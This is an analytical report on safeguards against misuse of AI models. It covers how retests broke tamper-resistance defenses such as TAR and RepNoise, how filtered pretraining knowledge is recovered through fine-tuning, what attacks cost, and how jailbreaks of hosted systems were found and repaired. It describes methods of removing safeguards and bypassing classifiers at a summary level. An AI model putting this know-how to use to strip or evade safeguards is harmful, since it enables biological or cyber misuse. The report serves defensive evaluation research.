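Qi and colleagues broke both TAR and RepNoise by repeating the developers' own attacks. They ran three attacks on TAR's biology model five times each, with different random choices during training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered only part of the knowledge, but the best run of each attack now scored above 60 percent. RepNoise's developers had used the training examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times, the most harmful resulting model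 was in some cases almost as harmful as the original model without RepNoise.

They also found that neither method had removed the knowledge it targeted. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency and ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on text that TAR's developers had chosen because it lacked the dangerous material. The model could not have learned that material from text that left it out, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

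Hossain and colleagues later tested more methods for TamperBench, applying seven defenses to each of three models with 8 billion weights. On the two instruction-trained models, four of the defenses (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score. SDD, like SEAM, is designed to make a model's answers worse when someone trains the model on harmful material. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

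The version of TAR that its own developers released did somewhat better in TamperBench, with a worst score of 0.76 instead of 0.88. Some of that improvement may have come from the model being less capable, because the score also depends on how specific and convincing the answers are.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance in training steps. The researchers fine-tuned defended models on biology at five speeds and counted the steps until each model scored 60 percent on the biology part of WMDP. At the slowest speed, the model defended with TAR was still at 31 percent after 510 steps. At the other four speeds, it reached 60 percent within 66 to 126 steps. An undefended model needed 10 steps at the fastest speed, so TAR made the quickest attack take about seven times as many steps. This ratio slightly overstates TAR's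 effect, because the undefended model started closer to 60 percent.

In a March 2026 review of the field, Casper and colleagues noted that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. The best result that outside testers had confirmed was around several hundred steps. The gap is real, but these figures exaggerate it because a model usually processes several examples in each step. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. The comparison is clearer for TAR because an early version of the paper made its claim in steps, reporting resistance to as many as 5,000.

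*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that methods requiring no further training also defeated TAR and SEAM to varying degrees, with TAR holding up better. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* describes a similar weakness in another model with a self-destructive safeguard and recommends that developers test against these training-free methods before releasing a model.

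### Why developers' own tests look better

The developers' published results fell within the range of the retests, and Qi and colleagues don't accuse anyone of misreporting. But a developer who runs an attack once may see it fail by luck. If an attack works one time in four, a single test will make the defense look sound 75 percent of the time, but an attacker who tries five times has about a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

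Averages can mislead in a similar way. The early version of the TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks on the biology model, 20 of which applied the same basic method to the same data with different settings. TAR's developers reported that a very common form of fine-tuning, which takes less compute, largely defeated it. Only two of the 28 attacks used that form, so it hardly affected the average. Someone choosing a safeguard would want to know about any attack that defeats it, however many others fail.

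Small technical choices in the attack also matter. Qi and colleagues repeated the same attacks with a widely used training program instead of the developers' own software, and the attacks worked more reliably. TAR seemed to depend on the attacker's training becoming unstable in its first few steps, and stabilizing methods that many engineers would use anyway largely overcame it. TAR's developers had chosen their measure of harm so that resistance would last beyond the first few steps. It did last against the attacks they simulated, but not against slightly different ones.

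A multiple-choice exam can underestimate what a model knows. TAR's first biology model scored about 25 percent when testers looked only at which answer letter it rated most probable. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 percent without any tampering. The model had partly lost the ability to pick a letter but had kept its knowledge of biology. The developers fixed this in a second version, but that version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

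Developers could avoid most of these errors by running each attack several times, reporting the worst result as well as the average, and asking outsiders to try. A harder problem is that developers design defenses around the attacks they know about. Tamirisa and colleagues rightly added new attacks when they found ones that broke earlier versions of TAR. But after a model is published, other people can devise new attacks, and the developer can no longer add defenses against them.

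### What ordinary users lose

TAR's developers reported that it lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The biology version's score fell from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. In independent tests, Hossain and colleagues found a larger loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam, where TAR scored about 18 percent and the undefended model about 45 percent. Random guessing would score 10 percent. About 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

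In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) tried to combine safety and usefulness in one score that is high only when a model has both. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps. Every 100 steps, they multiplied the share of dangerous biology questions that a model got wrong by its average score on three general exams. TAR came last, with about 0.15. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, and the circuit-breaking model scored 0.297.

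During the attack, the TAR model got about 92 percent of the dangerous questions wrong, but it also averaged only 14 percent on the general exams. Random guessing would get 75 percent of four-option questions wrong, so the TAR model was probably failing to give usable answers to questions of any kind. If so, its apparent safety was partly a result of that failure. The best defended model used latent adversarial training, which interferes with the model's internal activity during training. It scored 0.321, but each exam had only 100 questions, so its lead over the undefended model means very little.

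Two other defenses in TamperBench, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did even more damage. They cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, no better than guessing, and average harmfulness after deliberate tampering was still 0.70 or higher.

SEAM appears to do much less damage to a model's usefulness. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered average ability by less than one point and that people could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as well as before. But they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion weights, and the largest published models are many times that size.

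These losses could discourage developers from using such a defense. A developer publishes weights so that people will build on them. If a safer version is noticeably worse, most users will choose a competitor's model, and misuse of the developer's own model will fall mainly because fewer people use it.

### A limit on slowing attackers down

Rosati and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why methods like RepNoise are unlikely to stop a determined attacker. Domenic Rosati had led the development of RepNoise, so he had no obvious interest in finding that such methods fail.

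The theorem concerns defenses that slow down an attacker's training. The more sharply the loss curves around the current weights, the smaller the attacker's training steps must be, because a step that is too large overshoots and wrecks the model. With enough curvature, the safe steps are too small to have any effect.

Rosati and colleagues first used this idea to build a defense, SpecDef. It multiplies selected numbers in the model by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model gives the same answers but is extremely hard to train. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. With a factor of 10,000, retraining an 8-billion-weight Llama model on dangerous biology by a standard method wrecked the model after an average of 10 to 13 steps. Runs with another training method, Muon, lasted longer, and at the slowest speed some didn't wreck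 the model. With a factor of 100,000, every Muon run wrecked it. The defense changed scores on tests of ordinary ability by no more than about one point.

SpecDef interferes with all fine-tuning, harmless or harmful. A hospital could run the model but could not easily adapt it to its own notes, which removes one of the main reasons to want open weights.

The more serious problem is that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it fairly easily. Suppose M measures how far the defender has stretched the model's weights. According to the theorem, an attacker can reduce M to its *k*th root by making the model at most about *k* times larger. If M is 10,000, a model about four times the original size brings it down to 10, the fourth root. If the defender raises M by a factor of 10,000, to 100 million, the attacker needs a model about eight times the original size to get back to 10, which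 is only twice as large as before.

That still takes effort and some expertise. Rosati and colleagues describe SpecDef as useful against accidental misuse but not as a security measure. They also argue that other ways of slowing training either don't work or amount to the same kind of change in the weights, so the limit covers a broad class of defenses. The proof depends on technical assumptions about how the model is built, and it doesn't rule out every defense. For example, a method that truly removed the dangerous knowledge would not depend on slowing training. Casper and colleagues suspect there may be fundamental limits to removing knowledge after a model has learned it, but nobody has proved that.

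### Is the research worth continuing?

One argument against is that removing safeguards costs so little that even a large increase would leave it affordable. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defense that made the 50-cent removal in *Badllama 3* a hundred times as expensive would raise the price to $50, and only one person would have to pay it. The defense would have to multiply the cost by two million to reach the $1 million of the invented Control A, while TAR multiplied the number of steps by about seven.

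Attackers might find suitable training data harder to get than computing power, especially for specialized weapons knowledge, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much difference this makes. Attackers may not always need dangerous data, since training on harmless text revived biology knowledge in a model protected with TAR.

A weak defense can also do harm if people trust it. Qi and colleagues worry that flawed tests could give policymakers a false sense of security and influence decisions about which models to release. A company might release a dangerous model it would otherwise have kept closed because a paper reported that a defense withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps.

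The best argument for continuing this work is that some people weaken safeguards by accident. TamperBench reports that CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, cut a Llama model's average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 without lowering its MMLU-Pro score. The gain is modest, but it protects people who aren't trying to defeat the safeguard.

Defenses also work better against constrained attackers. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps, in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful. After they tuned Booster's settings, it cut one Qwen model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

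A company that hosts fine-tuning of a closed model can impose such limits, but nobody can impose them on someone with a private copy of the weights. Methods developed for open weights may therefore be more useful for closed models, where the company can also fix any safeguard that fails.

The research is also young, and some obvious ideas remain untried. Casper and colleagues note that developers have trained each defense against only a narrow range of attacks. They suggest using a wider range, running the training for longer or during pretraining, and studying and then imitating models that never learned a dangerous subject. Better tuning alone made defenses less damaging in five of the six cases that Hossain and colleagues compared.

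Tamirisa and colleagues also give a legal reason to make safeguards harder to remove. American law expects companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and a developer may have trouble showing that it took them if it knows that anyone can strip out a safeguard in minutes. A defense could count as a reasonable precaution without being unbreakable, though a court might also ask whether the developer should have published the model at all.

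Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims. A developer might state that a model keeps its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, or through 100 steps of a particular attack. Such claims would be useful to a company adapting the model for its customers, but much less useful to a government worried about weapons, because an attacker can choose a method that the claim doesn't cover.

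## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data last longer?

Pretraining data filtering tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, while tamper-resistant training tries to make dangerous knowledge the model already has hard to extract. In tests on language models, filtering has withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added later. But the computing for that much fine-tuning cost only about $200, and it will probably get cheaper.

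### The Deep Ignorance models

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents on weapons-related biology. They compared the models on the biology part of WMDP, the same benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues used to test TAR.

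The full filter had two steps. First, a program searched every document for 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model had drawn from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in. A small AI classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The keyword search alone would have removed too much harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

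The models trained first on 500 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with much more science. The "strong" filter used only the keyword search and removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it also used the classifier and removed 4.96 percent. Running both the keyword search and the classifier on all the text would have added only 0.83 percent to the computing used for training.

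Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25 percent in that format too.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
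|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing in the harder format, but better than guessing in ordinary multiple choice. They may have learned some of the biology despite the filtering, or learned tricks for choosing among the options. The weak filter barely reduced general knowledge.

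The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this throughout, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. A model that "resisted" may still have learned something from the papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as the amount of fine-tuning it took to recover the lost performance.

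The attack's four runs took about 17 hours in total on two GPUs. At $5 an hour per GPU, that comes to $170, or roughly $200. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run costs about $50.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and a few dozen training examples can undo the refusals on every subject at once. Filtering the training data keeps most of that knowledge out. An attacker who wants the missing knowledge has to find documents that contain it and train the model on them, and the work grows with the amount they want to add.

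Fine-tuning on harmless data is a good test of this explanation, because it can revive hidden knowledge but can't add dangerous knowledge the model never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise. TAR had failed a similar test. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

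Filtering never removes all of the dangerous knowledge, because filters miss documents and a model can work out some things from related subjects that stay in the training data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested what happens when a developer identifies only half of the text on the subjects it wants to remove. On those subjects, the filtered model performed as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training.

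Roland and colleagues did better by training a model with detachable parts, steering each sensitive subject into its own part, and then removing those parts. With half the labels missing, the result was equivalent to 60 percent of normal training instead of 85 percent. A developer could publish the model without the sensitive parts and keep the full version for trusted customers.

### Information in the prompt

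A model can use information it didn't learn in training if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in each prompt. The filtered models then answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two methods work well together. However, no defense they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summaries.

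The researchers argue that a model adds little in such cases, because someone who can find a document can also read it. That is true for an expert, but a novice may find the right paper and not understand it, and a model that explains it could be a real help.

A company that hosts its model can make use of this weakness. It could train the model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library only when a trusted scientist logs in. With open weights, however, the attacker decides what goes into the prompt.

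### Knowledge and behavior

Filtering works less well against bad behavior than against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies, they found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

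O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because behavior such as insulting people or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. A model can put an insult together from ordinary words, but it can't easily reconstruct an obscure laboratory result. Their hypothesis fits the experiments so far.

Leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data may make it easier or harder to train a model to refuse questions about it, depending on how the data is filtered. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in, removing either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases within them. When only the words and phrases were removed, a model trained to refuse medical questions did so twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, and it still answered other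 questions normally. When whole documents were removed, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. On medical text, their largest model with the finer filtering was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30.

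These numbers measure how much ability the models lost to filtering, but restoring it was much easier than they suggest. At the largest size, the finer filtering took 13 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, the earlier unlearning method that did poorly in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. Undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a much smaller lead than filtering had in *Deep Ignorance*.

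Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave the attacker half a million tokens at every model size, and the larger filtered models recovered less of what they had lost. That is far fewer tokens than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result shows that a small attack becomes less effective as models grow, but not how much training a full recovery would take.

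Developers might also make filtering harder to undo by combining it with other training methods. O'Brien and colleagues tried training their models on false biology documents, without much success, and some of the models' scores even rose. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported better results with a simpler method. It removed medical documents from the training data but used some of them at regular intervals to adjust the model's weights so that it became worse at predicting medical text.

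With filtering alone, a model with about 1 billion weights needed only 0.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Adding suppression raised this to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, adding suppression raised the number only threefold.

Both attacks are extremely cheap despite the twentyfold improvement. At $4 an hour for a GPU, the computing costs roughly a fifth of a cent for filtering alone and four cents with suppression. The models were small, and the test was easier than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written, without learning enough medicine to pass an exam.

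### Biological models

Some AI models work with genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes filtering the training data as the usual safeguard for models trained on genetic sequences. The developers of Evo 2, one such model, left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants.

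Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights. After less than one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, it predicted the sequences of some excluded viruses about as well as harmless sequences from its training data. Its predictions of the effects of mutations took longer to improve. After 29 GPU-hours, their correlation with laboratory results had risen from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect. That is still weak, though close to the score of a model trained without such filtering. Evo 2's internal activity also contained some useful information before any fine-tuning.

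There is no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so nobody knows exactly how much ability the filter removed. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training matching pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened as the models got larger, because the unfiltered ones improved faster.

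Fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed the gap at every model size. At 3 billion weights, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 GPU-hours and cost $47 to $79. In a smaller model that the researchers checked, restoring the viral ability slightly worsened performance on other proteins, by about a tenth of what the attacker regained.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data. They measured how well the models predicted proteins, not whether anyone could use them to cause harm. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

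More encouragingly, removing some families of viruses from the training data of a model with 650 million weights had little effect on its ability with other families, which suggests that the model needed data from each family to learn about that family. Restricting access to the most dangerous data might therefore keep both developers and attackers from training a model on them. This wouldn't help with data that are already public, which include most of the relevant protein data.

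### What developers do

OpenAI has already filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, especially for hazardous biology, using filters it built for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. Even so, gpt-oss did well on one biology test once it stopped refusing, so the filter clearly left a good deal of biology in the model.

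At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data and trained new models on the rest (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). On a test of harmful abilities, the models' margin above random guessing fell by 33 percent. On an exam where guessing scores 25 percent, a drop of that size would take a model from 55 to 45 percent, or from 30 points above guessing to 20. The models kept their useful abilities.

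O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no leading developer had given precise details of what it filtered, how much it removed or how it checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that says it "filtered harmful content" used something like the *Deep Ignorance* filter or something much weaker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defenses available, but a developer may not know what to remove because, as the framework warns, researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities.

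### How long does a removal cost keep its value?

A published model stays available for years, and the cost of attacking it falls over that time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level about threefold each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

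Suppose a developer wants an attack to cost at least $10,000 three years after release. If costs fall by a factor of d each year, the attack has to cost $10,000 × d³ at the start:

- With hardware improvements alone, 1.4³ is about 2.74, so the starting cost must be about $27,000.
- With both kinds of improvement, 4.2³ is about 74, so it must be about $740,000.

The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models costs $200. It would have to cost about 140 times as much to meet the lower target and 3,700 times as much to meet the higher one.

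The faster rate may not apply here, because it describes progress in training new models and the attacker has to work with an old one whose design is fixed. But attacks can improve faster than either rate, as methods for removing refusals did between 2022 and 2024. Nobody has worked on restoring filtered knowledge for as long, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might work better than theirs.

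The $10,000 target is also arbitrary, and only the first attacker has to spend that much. It might stop a casual attacker, but anyone who could pay for a laboratory to make a biological weapon could probably afford $10,000 for computing.

### Could size make up the difference?

The *Deep Ignorance* models are small, and larger models cost more to fine-tune. A simple way to estimate the cost for a larger model is

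C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the known cost of attacking a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for a model with N weights. The exponent k sets how quickly the cost rises with size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack if k is 1, and 100 times as much if k is 2.

This table starts from a $200 attack on a model with 7 billion weights. The last two columns show what the attack on the largest model would cost three years later.

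| k | 70 billion weights | 700 billion weights | After 3 years at 1.4 times a year | After 3 years at 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $630 | $2,000 | $730 | $27 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $7,300 | $270 |
| 1.5 | $6,300 | $200,000 | $73,000 | $2,700 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $730,000 | $27,000 |

To keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, k has to be at least 1.07 at the slower rate and about 1.8 at the faster rate for the model with 700 billion weights. For the model with 70 billion weights, k would have to be more than 2 even at the slower rate.

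Maiwald and colleagues' protein models give a rough idea of the real value of k. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. This implies a k of 1.5 to 1.9 for the first increase in size and 0.7 to 1.2 for the second. The drop may be noise, or it may mean the curve is flattening.

Glarou and Jaggi's results for language models suggest a lower k for filtering alone, about 0.9. The number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly as the models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, but the total computing needed still rose because each token takes more computing in a larger model. Adding suppression raised k to about 1.8, which would be enough to reach the lower target at 700 billion weights and nearly enough for the higher one. However, they used a weaker setting for the largest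 model, so results across sizes aren't perfectly comparable.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the omitted knowledge, measured as a share of the computing used for pretraining. The attack can still cost more in dollars on a larger model, because developers usually train larger models on more text, which makes pretraining much more expensive.

These experiments provide little evidence about a model with 700 billion weights, which is more than 200 times the size of the largest protein model. A larger model might learn the missing subject from fewer examples or infer more of it from the rest of its training data. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, so fine-tuning them takes less compute than fine-tuning a model of the same size that uses all its weights.

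### The cost of starting again

Even if the filter were perfect, an attacker would train an unfiltered model from scratch if that cost less than restoring the knowledge. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,632 GPU-hours to train. At $4 an hour, that is roughly $63,000, or about 300 times the cost of the attack.

This ceiling is high enough for the lower target of $27,000 but far below the higher one of $740,000. If the faster rate of decline is right, training such a model would cost about $850 after three years, so no safeguard on a model this small could keep an attacker's costs above $10,000 for that long.

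The ceiling matters less for large models. If developers increase the training text in proportion to the number of weights, a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computing to train, which would cost $6.3 million here. Only a very determined attacker would spend that much to retrain from scratch.

In practice, the limit could be higher or lower than the price of the computing. Training a model from scratch takes more skill than fine-tuning one, which raises the limit. But the attacker may need only a small model that knows one subject, and may not need to train anything if another developer has published a similar model without filtering its training data.

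### Data may cost more than computing

None of these calculations include the cost of collecting training data. O'Brien and colleagues used papers that other researchers had already collected for WMDP, whose datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to create. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get considerable expert help to build a good dataset. Truly dangerous information could be harder to collect than the fairly harmless material in WMDP.

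If they are right, data is a much larger obstacle than computing. A $30,000 dataset would meet the lower target by itself, and cheaper chips wouldn't reduce the price of an expert's time. But nobody knows how good the data has to be. Somebody could also build the dataset once and share it, and for protein models much of the work is already done.

### When an AI agent supplies the skill

The $200 also doesn't include the skill required, though a lack of skill stops only beginners. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more.

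AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, could supply much of that skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organization GovAI, lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models among the ways these agents could increase risk. GovAI considers data filtering a way to slow or deter attackers, not to block them.

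Suppose an amateur would have to pay an engineer $5,000, on top of $50 for the fine-tuning run itself. If an agent could do the engineer's work for $50, the total price would fall from $5,050 to $100. At the faster rate of decline, a fiftyfold drop like this would take more than two and a half years, but it could happen as soon as a capable agent came out.

Agents might also make data easier to collect by searching for papers, sorting them and discarding the useless ones. They would be less help with unpublished information or with judging whether a dangerous claim is true. A company that hosts a coding agent can try to detect and refuse such work, but nobody can do that when the agent itself runs on open weights.

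## How well do deployment-layer controls hold?

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), testers got past the safeguards of every AI system they tried. The best-defended systems took them hours, however, while some earlier ones had taken minutes. A company that hosts its model can also repair a safeguard after someone defeats it.

### How the layers work together

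A request to a hosted model passes through several controls. An *input classifier*, usually a smaller AI model, scores the request for signs of harm. The main model may still refuse a request that gets through, because the company has trained refusals into the weights. An *output classifier* then checks the answer. Later, the company can search its records for patterns that no single request would reveal, and close the accounts of people who seem to be misusing the service.

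Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers block clearly dangerous hacking requests. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to look for security flaws, which could come from an attacker or a defender, and some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Someone who gets only slightly past the classifiers gets help that was unlikely to be dangerous anyway, because the requests in the margin are the easiest to get through.

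An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered blocked requests instead. Anthropic found that this brought Fable 5 down to about Opus 4.8's level on hacking tests.

A classifier with a wide safety margin raises many false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A company that closed an account after a single alarm would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

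Monitoring lets the company wait for better evidence. At the same error rate, a customer who sends 100 harmless requests would have one blocked on average and would almost never have ten blocked. Someone looking for a way past the classifiers may be blocked hundreds of times. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute's testers sent one system thousands of automated prompts before its safeguards failed. An attacker who did that from a single account would be easy to notice and ban.

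Classifiers don't work for people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. A security engineer looking for flaws in an employer's software would trigger them constantly. Identity checks are meant to solve this by letting the AI company confirm who the engineer is and then relax the classifiers.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organizations that need to do work that Fable blocks can apply for Mythos through one program for cybersecurity teams or another for life scientists. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so access to Mythos depends on who the customer is rather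 than how much they are willing to pay.

Anthropic continues to monitor customers after vetting them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. For customers who don't want Anthropic to keep any data, it is preparing a system that will monitor data stored on their own equipment. Until that system is ready, some cybersecurity customers can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data, so it has to rely more on having vetted them well.

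The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For hacking and protein design, Anthropic published only the Mythos scores, so outsiders can't use them to work out how much the safeguards reduce Fable's performance in those subjects.

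Anthropic could not keep the two versions apart if it published the weights, because users could simply leave out the classifiers.

### Repairing a bypass

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and its safeguards faced a public test within days. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and restored access to Fable 5 on July 1.

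The repair took less than three weeks and covered every user at once, but the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

Anthropic says the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the bypass was minor, but it reports that government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

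Only some bypasses need an emergency response. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to develop a scale that would rate a bypass by how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Ease of discovery matters because once anyone can look up a bypass, others can reuse it with almost no additional effort until the provider fixes it.

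A fix may stop only the attack that somebody reported. Penligent, a security company, writes that OpenAI fixed the specific bypasses that British testers had found in GPT-5.6 before its release, but that the testers expected to find similar ones if they kept looking. A provider also can't fix a bypass it doesn't know about. Anthropic invites security researchers to report bypasses through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, but a criminal who finds one has good reason not to report it.

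### How much effort does a bypass take?

Testers usually look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to comply with a wide range of harmful requests. A trick that works once is much less useful to someone who needs help at every stage of a project.

The table gives published results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Fable 5 results come from SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*, the GPT-5.6 results from Penligent's account of OpenAI's report, and the ChatGPT results from The Star.

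| System | Subject | Expert effort | What the testers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system, 2024–2025 | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, which they had to invent |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, as of May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours | Hacking tips |
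| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Hacking | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Hacking | About 2 days | Actions in several steps, but no complete long tasks |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking | Hours, in some rounds | Universal jailbreaks that worked on long tasks |

The biology results are the clearest evidence of progress, because the effort required rose roughly fortyfold between two systems released six months apart. The 2026 results can't show whether the increase has continued, because they concern a different subject. AISI also warned that its Fable 5 results were interim and that the time they took did not measure how Fable compares with other systems. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it evidently doesn't count AISI's technique as one.

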